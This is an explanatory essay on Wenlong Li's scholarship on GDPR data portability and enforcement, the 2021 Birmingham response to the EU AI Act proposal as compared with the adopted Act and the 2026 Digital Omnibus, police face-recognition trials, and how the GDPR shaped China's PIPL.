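# Wenlong Li on legally trustworthy AI and Chinese data and AI regulation

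## Wenlong Li's career and his work on data portability

Wenlong Li is a legal scholar and research professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He writes in English on data protection and AI law in Europe and China. According to his author page at *Internet Policy Review*, a journal of internet regulation, he also contributes to a working group on China's national standards for anonymisation, the removal of identifying information from data. Before Zhejiang he moved back and forth between universities and large Chinese technology companies, and the dates of those moves help make sense of his publications.

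Most of these career details come from Aston University. After a first law degree in China, Li worked at Tencent's internet and society institute from June 2014 to September 2015, then took a doctorate in information technology law at Edinburgh, which he finished in 2019. In February 2020 he became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Birmingham, where he co-founded the LEADS Lab, a research group, and co-wrote the 2021 response to the EU's AI Act proposal. He left for Alibaba Research in February 2022. In October 2023 he became research lead in the privacy office of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *CDCS Research Associate*, a profile from Edinburgh's Centre for Data, Culture & Society, says he worked there on the governance of generative AI and on children's data. He joined Aston Law School in Birmingham as a lecturer in November 2024. He later listed an affiliation in Zhejiang in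 Li and Zhang (2025), *GDPR enforcement trends for companies in all sectors*, which he wrote with Yueming Zhang of Ghent University about the enforcement news of summer 2025.

Several of Li's works have publication dates from his years in industry. His chapter *Between incrementalism and revolution* (2022) came out two months after he joined Alibaba, but his draft of it (2021) is dated 28 July 2021, when he was at Birmingham. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on whether European data protection law works, appeared as a preprint in the month he moved from Alibaba to ByteDance. Aston University's *Browse by Aston Author* (2025) lists two more works for 2024, when he was at ByteDance until November: an article with Jiahong Chen on Europe's influence on Chinese data law, and a chapter with Dan Yang on enforcement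 across borders.

The review's title page gives Li's affiliation as Edinburgh's Centre for Data, Culture & Society, where he did hold an associate post, and the authors declare no conflict of interest. It does not mention Alibaba or ByteDance. The omission is relevant because the paper argues, among other things, that fines on technology giants are a poor measure of the law's success. It doesn't make the argument wrong, and the other four authors all worked at universities.

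### Three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018 and covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can demand to see, correct or delete what it holds on them. According to DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, national authorities enforce the regulation with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

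China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), the country's first comprehensive statute on personal data, took effect on 1 November 2021. It shares many concepts with the GDPR, including a right to data portability, but its lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is part of the state's system of internet control.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and places light duties or none on most other systems.

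### What Article 20 gives a user

Li first studied the GDPR's article on data portability. Policymakers wanted people to be able to move their data from one service to another because that would help competition, consumers and innovation, but it was much less obvious how it would protect anyone's data. His doctoral thesis, *Data portability as a new means of data protection?* (2019), starts from this puzzle.

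Article 20 entitles a person to receive their data from an organisation and pass it on to another without hindrance. It also entitles them to have the first organisation send the data directly to the second, "where technically feasible". Wong and Henderson (2019) go through the conditions in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*.

The data must concern the person, and the person must have "provided" it. European regulators read "provided" broadly to include both what someone types or uploads and what a service records as they use it, but not what the service infers from that data. So a listener can take their play history from a music service, but not the taste profile the service computed from it.

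Portability also applies only to automated processing based on consent or on a contract with the person. It therefore excludes paper files, data necessary for a public task, and data that a company holds under a legitimate interest, a GDPR basis that does not require consent.

The GDPR requires organisations to provide the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable" format but defines none of those terms. The UK regulator suggests simple open file types such as CSV and JSON. But organisations do not have to make their systems compatible with those of competitors, so a user may receive a lawful file that no other service can import.

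An organisation has a month to answer a portability request, or three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge a fee. Wong and Henderson tested this with 230 real requests and completed 172 (74.8%), including those where the organisation replied that it held no data. Some of the files they received did not meet the format rule, and some organisations confused portability with other rights.

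The last condition, that the right "shall not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others", is the difficult one. Suppose Ana wants to leave one photo-sharing service for another and take her 500 pictures with her. Her friend Ben appears in 40 of them, and the rest are landscapes. She uploaded them all herself, under a contract, to a service that stores them automatically, so the whole album qualifies for portability. But the 40 pictures are also Ben's personal data, and he has no contract with the new service and may never have heard of it.

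Ben also has a right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten. Its exceptions include freedom of expression and public health, according to FutureLearn's *Right to erasure and right to data portability*. If Ben makes a successful request before Ana switches services, the old service deletes pictures she was about to take with her. If he makes it afterwards, the old service deletes its copies, but the new one keeps displaying his face. Article 19 requires a company to tell recipients of the data about an erasure, but if Ana downloaded the album and uploaded it herself, the old service doesn't know who the recipient is.

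Li's *A tale of two rights* (2018), published in *International Data Privacy Law*, examines this potential conflict between portability and erasure. The conflict is only potential because the two rights do not clash over the 460 landscapes. Where they do clash, Article 20 gives little guidance. Its third paragraph preserves the right to erasure and its fourth protects other people, but neither specifies what a company should do when Ana and Ben write in the same week. If the company withheld every picture with a second person in it, social network users would have very little to move, but if it sent everything, it would be ignoring Ben. This is why *Data Portability and Privacy*, a white paper from Facebook's owner, Meta, lists "whose data should be portable?" among its questions.

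Moving data does not delete it, so Ana's album stays on the old service until she makes a separate erasure request.

### A consumer right or a privacy right?

The next year Li won a student essay competition run by the publisher Privacy Laws & Business. In *Navigating the right to data portability in the EU's GDPR*, he observes that data protection, consumer protection and competition law were converging in the EU, and that each had introduced its own schemes to make data flow. He asks whether the GDPR also pursues consumer welfare, as consumer protection and competition law do, and whether lawyers should merge the portability right with those fields' schemes or keep it distinct.

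Wong and Henderson recount that before the GDPR, portability belonged to competition law, as a remedy for companies that lock their customers in. EU consumer law was also about to get a version. Janal (2017), in *Data Portability*, compares Article 20 of the GDPR with the Commission's proposal for contracts on digital content. The proposed consumer right covered more than Article 20, because it included everything the customer had supplied or generated, personal or not, but customers could use it only when ending the contract, whereas Article 20 is available at any time.

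Li's question matters for a company that gives Ana a lawful file no rival can import. The company has done its duty if Article 20 exists to give people control over their data, but it has achieved nothing if Article 20 exists so that customers can switch services. Sitra's *The right to data portability in the fair data economy*, a study from Finland's public innovation fund, argues that privacy and consumer protection are not enough and that consumers also need an economic right in their data. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey, whom Wong and Henderson cite, stresses individual control instead. The text of Article 20 fits her reading better because it leaves out inferred data and does not require compatibility between services, the two things a customer who wants to switch would miss most.

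### How the EU and the UK tried to revive the right

In his 2022 chapter, Li compares the plans that the EU and the UK had by 2021 to make data portability more useful. He argues that political compromise had placed undue constraints on Article 20 of the GDPR, which both the EU and the UK meant to lift without changing the regulation's text. In his view, the EU could revive the right only by leaving its "conceptual maze" and attending to what consumers need. He commends the UK for starting from consumers and their ability to act, but warns that the same approach could gradually weaken protection.

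Li finished the draft before any of the main laws had passed, so it is possible to check it against them.

| Law | Who must hand over data | Which data | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 (2018) | Organisations relying on consent or contract | Personal data the person provided | A file; direct transfer where feasible |
| EU Digital Markets Act (duties from March 2024) | The largest platforms, or "gatekeepers" | Data the user provided or generated on the platform | Free, with continuous and real-time access |
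| EU Data Act (mostly from September 2025) | Companies holding data from connected products | Data from using the product, personal or not | To the user or a third party the user picks |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Businesses in sectors that ministers choose | Customer and business data that ministers specify | As ministers lay down in regulations |

Li was right about the method, as the EU left Article 20 unchanged and built new rights around it. The Digital Markets Act provides continuous access to data instead of a one-off file. The Data Act drops Article 20's restriction to data processed under consent or contract, so the owner of a smart watch or connected car can obtain its readings whatever the manufacturer's legal basis for collecting them. ByteDance was one of the first gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act and had to comply while Li was working there.

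His complaint about the maze also still holds. A European who wants to move data now has to work out whether the holder is a gatekeeper, whether the data came from a connected product and, if neither, whether the old conditions of Article 20 apply. *What if you move on from your AI companion?*, an article on AI agents, imagines a user who switches to another assistant and takes along the preferences and history that the first one built up. It concludes that this seems unlikely today. That must be partly because so much of what makes an assistant personal is inferred data, which Article 20 does not cover.

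The UK half of the comparison is harder to judge. The 2025 Act does start with the customer, and its model is open banking, the British scheme under which banks share account data with apps that a customer approves. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Act supplies a framework for rules on sharing customer data. Ministers still have to create the rights sector by sector, and until they do, British consumers have little beyond the UK version of Article 20. As for the slippery slope, Parliament did amend the UK's version of the GDPR in the same Act, which is the pairing Li worried about. He did not foresee that the EU would follow, which has made the contrast between a cautious EU and a loosening UK weaker than it was in 2021. Taylor Wessing also reports that in 2025 the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of significant changes to the GDPR and to the Data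 Act, which had only just begun to apply.

### Does the GDPR work?

Li and four colleagues reviewed the empirical evidence on what the GDPR as a whole does for people. They searched seven academic databases for peer-reviewed studies in English, published between 1995 and March 2022, that reported data on EU data protection law, and checked the top 100 results on Google Scholar for any they had missed. At least two of them screened and voted on each paper, and a third settled disagreements. The searches returned 380 papers, and they report reviewing about 100.

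Li and colleagues sort these into four groups: how people perceive the law, whether its mechanisms operate as intended, what it does to the economy, and what its vaguer concepts mean in practice. An April version, *Mapping the Empirical Literature of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (2025), renames the groups but keeps the same cut-off date. The journal *Computer Law and Security Review* had accepted it by then, according to the University of Glasgow page for co-author *Dr Zihao Li*.

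The results on data portability are poor. One team read 160 privacy policies from makers of internet-connected devices. Half never mentioned portability or interoperability, and none explained how to have data sent directly to another company. The same team tested four widely available systems and could not exercise the right to portability on any of them. Privacy policies in general are also hard to read. In a test of policies from 300 popular websites, nearly 97% scored below the recommended level of readability.

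After the GDPR took effect, a group of researchers measured a 12% fall in page views and online sales among websites that use Adobe's analytics software. In other work, the group found that large websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, while the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The law seems to have helped the biggest data collectors against smaller rivals, at least at first, although many people had hoped it would restrain those big companies.

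Li and colleagues do not combine these findings into an overall verdict. They conclude that asking whether the GDPR has "succeeded" is the wrong question, because the law is a bundle of mechanisms that sometimes conflict, and each needs to be measured by its own standard. They also find that almost nobody had measured the GDPR against its own stated aims. Researchers had relied on data that was easy to get, from surveys and from documents anyone can download. As a result, the right of access had been the subject of more studies than all the other individual rights combined, and some parts of the law had not been studied at all.

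That is persuasive about the evidence but a little convenient as an answer, because a legislature deciding whether to amend the GDPR has to reach some overall view. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) reach one on a narrower question in *Innovation and the GDPR*, published in the same journal. They agree that the research is thin and that some well-known papers have serious flaws, but still judge that on balance the law is significantly harming innovation in Europe. Li and colleagues would reply that a law protecting a fundamental right may be worth an economic cost, though they also say that evaluators should not ignore reliable evidence of side effects.

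The review has limits. The newest studies it covers were already three years old when the journal accepted it. Its search terms included the word "empirical", which computer scientists who measure websites often have no reason to use. It also gets at least one figure wrong, crediting Wong and Henderson with 320 portability requests when their 2019 article reports 230.

### Who enforces it

Fines are the best-known measure of the GDPR, and they depend on how about thirty national authorities work together. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU base takes the lead. For Meta, this is the Irish authority. Other authorities can object, and a joint body, the European Data Protection Board, settles disputes. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, blames this reliance on national authorities for inconsistent application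 of the law. Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design?*, see serious problems, especially in cross-border cases.

In their 2024 chapter, Li and Yang describe the arrangement as polycentric, meaning that many centres of authority keep their autonomy and coordinate with one another. They find two faults that recent initiatives by the Board have not fully fixed. First, no authority takes the lead when a company has no base in the EU, such as Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from pictures on the web. Second, some conflicts between authorities, as in the cases against Meta, cannot be resolved. Li and Yang propose basing structural reform on polycentricity. In *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, Brito Bastos and Pałka instead want an EU authority to handle cases of common European concern. This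 looks like the more direct solution for Clearview because it would settle who is responsible, although the EU authority would still have to collect fines from a company with no assets in Europe.

Li has since begun studying whether GDPR fines are collected. *Does the EU GDPR really bite?*, which he wrote with Zhang, compares the fines that authorities announce with the sums they receive, and reports that the largest remain unpaid while technology companies fight them in court.

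## The 2021 response to the EU's AI Act proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and took comments until August. Li, then at Birmingham, was one of seven members of the LEADS Lab who replied. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) welcome the move from voluntary ethics codes to binding law, but argue that the draft would not protect people well enough. They signed it jointly and did not mark who wrote which part, so its arguments belong to all seven.

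### The gap in the 2019 guidelines

In April 2019 a group of 52 experts, about half of them from industry, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* at the Commission's request. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but their seven voluntary requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, deal only with the ethical and robust parts. Of the seven Birmingham authors, Smuha coordinated the expert group until July 2019 and Yeung was a member, according to their later book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*.

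Smuha and colleagues define the lawful part through a standard they call "legally trustworthy AI". It requires the law to promote fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and the AI systems the law permits not to damage them. They argue that obeying existing rules is not enough, because almost any system would then be trustworthy in a country with no relevant rules.

To protect fundamental rights, the law must make the right people responsible for the harms and wrongs that AI causes. The rule of law requires effective enforcement, remedies for victims, and rules that are clear and consistent with other laws. Democracy requires that people have a say in the rules and enough information to challenge the AI systems that affect them.

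Few European legislators would disagree with any of this. The disagreement begins with how the law should protect a right.

### Rights and acceptable risks

Under European human rights law, anyone who interferes with a right such as privacy must prove that the interference has a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, and that it is necessary and proportionate. A court or similar independent body decides whether they have done so.

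The Commission's proposal worked more like the rules for toys or medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) had to identify and reduce the risks and make sure that any remaining risk was "judged acceptable", a judgment the provider made itself. Smuha and colleagues object that this lets a company with a product to sell decide how much interference with other people's rights is acceptable, without even consulting them.

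The response gives a hypothetical example of a system that identifies teenagers who need therapy to keep them from reoffending. An authority then uses the system's scores to decide which teenagers, including those with no conviction, get public benefits or a training place. The proposal did not make clear whether this would be misuse or who would decide, and the authors doubted that an average provider could work through such questions. They recommended that providers explain in plain language why any interference is necessary and proportionate, and that an independent body be able to review the explanation.

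They had a similar complaint about the high-risk list. It named uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment and policing, and the Commission could add new uses only within those areas. High-frequency trading fits none of them, so the Commission could not add it, even though it can destabilise markets. The list also left out software that predicts where crime will happen, rather than who will commit it, although such software can repeatedly send more police to the same poor neighbourhoods. Li and his co-authors wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas after public consultation. They also suggested general risk criteria, so that the rules would also cover dangerous systems that nobody had listed.

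### Checks, complaints and the missing public

Most providers of listed systems would assess their own compliance and then attach the CE mark, the label already used on toys and electrical goods. Smuha and colleagues note that the company PIP sold over 400,000 breast implants made with industrial silicone in violation of the mark's requirements. They recommended independent checks before sale for more systems, especially in policing and migration. But an independent body had assessed PIP and missed the fraud, so more outside checks would help only if they were more effective than that one.

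The proposal left the technical detail to European standards bodies, where consumer and civil society groups have much less money and expertise than industry. Li and colleagues wanted public-interest groups to help write the standards, because a technical standard can settle a political question, such as how many errors a system may make about the people it assesses. National authorities would enforce the Act, and Li and colleagues warned that these authorities could be as short of staff and money as those that enforce the GDPR.

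The proposal gave no role to the people on whom companies and governments use AI. It gave them no right to complain to an authority, seek a remedy or demand information. The authors recommended all three rights, and a right not to be subjected to a prohibited or non-compliant system. They also wanted the public to have a say in changes to the high-risk list, and those affected to have a say in what counts as an acceptable risk.

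### A worked case: searching for a suspect at a station

Real-time remote biometric identification includes comparing every face that passes through a railway station with a suspect's photograph. The proposal prohibited its use for law enforcement in public places, with three exceptions. Police could search for victims such as missing children, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for people suspected of crimes on the European arrest warrant list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud is on that list, so police could scan a station for a fraud suspect if the offence met the sentence threshold, national law allowed the practice, and a judge or independent authority approved.

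Smuha and colleagues say that this prohibition "barely deserves its title". The police would have to process the faces of a great many travellers to find one man. The cameras would remain after the search, and people who cannot tell whether anyone is using them may be afraid to attend a protest. The ban did not cover border agencies, intelligence services or private companies. It also did not cover systems that sort people by apparent ethnicity or supposedly read their emotions, which Smuha and colleagues call pseudoscience. They wanted to extend the ban to every public body with coercive powers, and to forbid those bodies from using emotion recognition or live sorting in public places.

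Article 5 of the Act as adopted would prohibit this search. The exception for suspects now covers 16 kinds of serious crime, including murder, rape and terrorism but not fraud, and applies only if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even for those crimes, police must normally assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval in advance.

But the police could still search recorded footage from the station for the fraud suspect. The Act treats that as high-risk and requires approval within 48 hours. The ban also still applies only to law enforcement, so a shopping centre that scans its customers is subject to the GDPR instead. The objection about cameras remains, because the police need the same equipment to search for a murderer as for a fraudster.

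The response recommended banning police use of emotion recognition and treating other uses as high-risk. The Act does almost the reverse, classifying police use as high-risk and banning the technology in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### The recommendations and the 2024 Act

The table compares the main recommendations with the Act as adopted in 2024. A match does not show that the Birmingham response caused the change, because Europe's data protection authorities had already called for some of the same bans in June 2021, and many other groups lobbied over the three years of negotiation.

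| Recommendation in 2021 | The Act in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban harmful manipulation even when it is not subliminal | Article 5 adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Adopted |
| Extend the social scoring ban to private actors | Article 5 applies to everyone | Adopted |
| Widen the ban on live biometric identification | Article 5 narrows the exceptions but still covers only law enforcement | Partly adopted |
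| Ban emotion recognition by police | Article 5 bans it only at work and in education | Rejected |
| List emotion recognition and biometric sorting as high-risk | Annex III lists both, the sorting only where it uses sensitive traits | Adopted |
| Let the Commission add new prohibitions | Article 112 requires a yearly review, but only the legislature can add a ban | Partly adopted |
| Let the Commission add new high-risk areas | Article 7 keeps it within the eight areas | Rejected |
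| Use general criteria to catch unlisted systems | Article 6 uses criteria only to let listed systems out | Rejected |
| Make providers justify interference with rights, subject to review | Article 27 makes public bodies and some private users assess the impact and notify an authority | Partly adopted |
| Require more independent checks before sale | Article 43 may require them for biometric systems; other listed uses keep self-assessment | Partly adopted |
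| Create a complaints procedure | Article 85 lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority | Adopted |
| Give affected people a right to information | Article 86 gives them an explanation of significant decisions | Partly adopted |
| Give them a right to redress | No such right | Rejected |
| Give the public a say in the high-risk list | No such right; an advisory forum includes civil society | Rejected |
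| Cover intelligence agencies and military AI | Article 2 excludes both | Rejected |

The final Act followed the 2021 response more closely where that only meant adding a practice to a list than where it would have meant changing how the law works. The response had warned that providers would find creative ways to argue that their systems did not belong on the high-risk list, but Article 6 now gives them an official way to escape most of the duties for listed systems. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document and register that decision, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people. Smuha and Yeung trace the idea to the Council, which represents national governments, and note that the Parliament kept it.

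The AI Act's right to complain is also weaker than the GDPR's. Under the GDPR, an authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can take the authority to court. Article 85 of the AI Act only requires the authority to take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. The authors had hoped that a separate AI liability law would fill the gap in redress. The Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

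They also wanted checks on the origin of training data, and asked whether the EU should accept data collected in violation of people's rights abroad. Their example was data from China, whose people had "less extensive privacy rights". China adopted the PIPL fifteen days after the date on the response. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider where their data came from, but does not exclude data collected in violation of rights abroad outright.

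Neither the proposal nor the response dealt with general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Council and the Parliament later added rules for these models, which now take up a chapter of the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for postponing them: technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

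| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions from the Omnibus | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

As of December 2026, the prohibitions apply, but the duties for high-risk systems, including the impact assessment in Article 27, do not. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the high-risk list, so it probably has little practical effect until the end of 2027.

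The new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Smuha and colleagues had predicted that a fixed list of bans would go out of date, and it did within two years. They had also feared that a new regulation could take several years. This one took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to signature, though the bans were added to a bill that legislators already wanted to pass quickly.

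The Omnibus still requires registration of systems that providers have exempted from the high-risk list, but with less information. It also makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. This partly addresses the response's complaint about relying on national authorities.

### Is AI a product?

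The Commission had reasons for borrowing from product safety law. Product rules make a company find faults before it sells anything, whereas a court usually acts after somebody has suffered harm. The provider knows its system best, and one assessment lets it sell across the EU. People keep their rights under the GDPR and discrimination law, so the AI Act did not need to repeat them. The EU's power to pass the Act came mainly from its authority over the single market, which Smuha and colleagues concede might rule out some of their recommendations.

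This argument works well for errors that a company can measure, such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified women, but it is much weaker when people disagree about whether anyone should use a system at all. For example, a face-recognition system that never made a mistake would do very well in a safety test, but its accuracy would also make it ideal for identifying protesters.

Smuha and Yeung remain sceptical of the final Act. They think it may deliver far less than it promises, because it leaves crucial regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective ways for people to seek redress. They dismiss the Parliament's added references to democracy and the rule of law as little more than rhetoric, since the underlying product-safety approach did not change. Both helped write the 2021 response, so their chapter restates its case more than it provides independent support. Li did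 not co-write the chapter.

Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

Under the Commission's approach, a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, which is supposed to make self-assessment workable. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. These delays are a problem for the Commission's approach, but also for the Birmingham response. If the EU could not set up enough assessors for the few systems that need outside checks, it would have struggled even more with the wider checks that the response proposed.

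### Testing face recognition on the public

The 2021 response noted that no binding rules covered "in-the-wild" testing, meaning trials of AI among the public, outside the laboratory. A company or police force could call its use of a system an experiment and avoid the rules for actual use. Li returned to this problem with Karen Yeung, who led the Birmingham lab, in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (2025), which compares police trials of live face recognition in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020.

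The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'*, a summary of the study, counts ten trials by London's Metropolitan Police and 69 by South Wales Police. The systems in Berlin and Nice searched for volunteers, while those in London searched for people wanted by the police, so a match could lead to an arrest. Yeung and Li question whether the London deployments were just trials.

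The difference also affects what a trial can show. If the organisers know which volunteers walked past a camera, they can count how many the system missed. A search for wanted people cannot give that number by itself, because nobody knows how many of them were in the crowd.

Yeung and Li conclude that the trials took place in a largely ungoverned "wild west". As Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports, they found that the tests had produced no clear evidence of the technology's benefits and had not examined its full effects on people and institutions. They require responsible testing to meet three conditions:

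- **Epistemic:** the test has to produce sound evidence about the question it claims to answer.
- **Legal:** it must have a proper basis in law and respect people's rights.
- **Ethical:** those running it must protect the people it may harm, including bystanders.

A case against South Wales Police shows why the legal condition matters. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

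Gikay (2026), in a response to a British government consultation, argues that live face recognition has already shown clear benefits, and cites the Metropolitan Police's own 2025 report on the suspects and wanted people the technology helped to catch. This argument does not contradict Yeung and Li's finding about trials that ended in 2020. The report is also limited evidence, because we can't tell from a count of arrests how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or what burden the scanning placed on everyone else.

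Yeung and Li offer their conditions as a guide to Article 60 of the AI Act, which now regulates real-world tests of high-risk systems. A provider needs an approved plan and, normally, the informed consent of the people it tests. Police may skip consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on those people. A trial like London's, where a match could lead to arrest, would be hard to fit within that rule. The Act does not bind British police, who still have no dedicated statute on live face recognition.

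The EU's Omnibus has extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. It also lets national governments permit real-world tests in sectors with their own safety regimes, including road vehicles, if they first adopt a framework with safeguards. In 2021, Smuha and colleagues used driverless cars on public roads as their example of a dangerous experiment on people who had never agreed to take part.

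## How far Europe's data protection law shaped China's

The PIPL resembles the GDPR so closely that lawyers have called it China's version of the European law. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*, ask why China would copy a law that protects a fundamental right when its own legal order recognises no such right. They answer that China borrowed from the GDPR to finish a statute it had been trying to write since 2005, and predict that China will apply the statute for its own purposes.

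The usual explanation is the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is de facto when a foreign company follows EU rules to do business in Europe, and de jure when another country writes similar rules into its own law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already follows EU rules has a reason to lobby for them at home.

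According to Bradford, countries copy the GDPR because they want personal data to flow freely from the EU, because their large companies already comply with it, and because they regard it as the "gold standard".

### Why these reasons fit China poorly

Companies can send personal data from the EU without extra safeguards to countries with an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects such data well enough. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down such decisions for the United States, partly because of the American government's access to the data. Li and Chen consider it unrealistic to expect China to pass the same test, given its extensive digital surveillance, and they note that neither side has seriously discussed an adequacy decision. But Chinese lawmakers did want foreign recognition. Lee (2021), in *Personal Data, Global Effects*, points out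 that Article 12 of the draft PIPL set a goal of mutual recognition of data protection rules with other countries.

Li and Chen also argue that China has little digital trade with Europe to protect. They cite Eurostat figures for information services in 2021, when the EU had a deficit of €563.6 million with the United States and a surplus of €2.7 million with China. These figures are weak support because a trade balance is the difference between exports and imports, which can be small even when the volume of trade is large. Information services are also only one part of digital trade.

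On corporate lobbying, Li and Chen note that Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market and that the state keeps Chinese technology companies under tight control. They add that European regulators had taken little action against Chinese companies apart from TikTok. According to Aston University, Li had by then joined the privacy office of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but the article gives only his Edinburgh affiliation and declares no competing interests. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China, so the GDPR now significantly affects at least one Chinese company. Chinese companies can also influence their own regulators. *Adaptive Sovereignty* (Su and Zhang, 2025) cites research that found that lobbying by platforms such as Didi, a ride-hailing company, was behind China's later decision to relax its data-export rules.

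Bradford's third reason is the GDPR's reputation. Li and Chen doubt that a government so insistent on controlling its own internet would admire the EU. Yet they later write that the EU model prevailed in China mainly because of its "ideational power or regulatory capacity", and so concede much of Bradford's point.

Before the PIPL existed, Bradford warned that because the Chinese state uses data for social control, EU-style rules on paper would not necessarily mean much in practice. Li and Chen quote this warning and reach a similar conclusion. They disagree with her more about why China copied the GDPR than about what it will do with the law.

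### China's earlier laws

Li and Chen name their alternative after the gravity assist, a spaceflight technique in which a probe uses a planet's gravity to gain speed or change course on its way elsewhere. In their account, a country draws on a more powerful foreign law to overcome obstacles at home while pursuing different goals. The foreign law is one "source of gravity", and the country's own earlier laws are others.

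China's protection of privacy and personal information began in civil law. The General Principles of 1986 protected privacy only through reputation, so a person whose secrets were exposed had to show damage to their reputation. The Tort Liability Law of 2009 recognised privacy separately. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, also protects personal information, but as an "interest", which has a lower status than a right.

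Criminal law came next, with amendments in 2009 and 2015 that made it a crime to sell, supply or buy personal information illegally if the consequences were serious. For a time prosecutors did more than anyone else to enforce data protection in China, although high thresholds limited them to cases involving large amounts of data. In 2012 the Standing Committee of the national legislature issued a short decision on personal information. An amendment to consumer law then introduced informed consent, but companies could often assume customers had agreed or ask them afterwards.

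Many people then expected China to pass a general data protection law. In 2016 the legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law instead, a choice Li and Chen attribute to the policy of cyber sovereignty, the state's claim to control its own networks, data and online content. China had announced the policy at its World Internet Conference in 2014. The law gave people rights to correct and delete their data, but it largely exempted the public sector and tightly restricted the storage of data abroad.

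Meanwhile, three unofficial bills prepared the ground for the PIPL:

- **2005:** Zhou Hanhua, a law professor working for a government office, took principles and individual rights from the EU directive that preceded the GDPR, but wrote separate rules for public bodies and companies.
- **2017:** Wu Xiaoling, a member of the national legislature, followed the GDPR and expanded individual rights, including a right to decide how others use one's information.
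- **2019:** Zhang Xinbao, also a law professor, concentrated on oversight, with certification schemes and an expert committee. Many of these ideas did not reach the final law.

This history explains features of the PIPL that a comparison with the GDPR cannot, such as why so many ministries share its enforcement. It also raises a problem for Li and Chen, who say that legal scholars brought European rules into Chinese lawmaking through their academic work. If those scholars borrowed the rules because they thought them good, that is closer to Bradford's account than to a strategy of the state.

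### What China borrowed

Li and Chen call the second stage "strategic acceleration". By 2020 the GDPR was tested and respected, so China could save time and gain legitimacy by copying the parts that suited it.

| Subject | PIPL | GDPR | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations abroad | Article 3 covers those that serve people in China or analyse their behaviour | Article 3 does the same for people in the EU | Close |
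| Personal data | Article 4: concerns an "identified or identifiable" person | Article 4: the same key phrase | Close |
| Principles, such as collecting no more than necessary | Articles 5–9 and 19 | Article 5 | Similar |
| Access, correction, deletion, portability | Articles 45–47 | Articles 15–17 and 20 | Similar, with less detail in the PIPL |
| Impact assessments and breach notices | Articles 55 and 57 | Articles 33–35 | Similar |
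| Exceptions to limits on storage time | Article 19: any administrative regulation can create one | Article 5: narrower | Partial |
| Regulator | Article 60: government departments, coordinated by the CAC | Article 52: independent authorities | Different |
| Sending data abroad | Articles 38–39: a route set by the state, and consent too where consent is the legal basis | Articles 46 and 49: safeguards or, in some situations, consent alone | Different |

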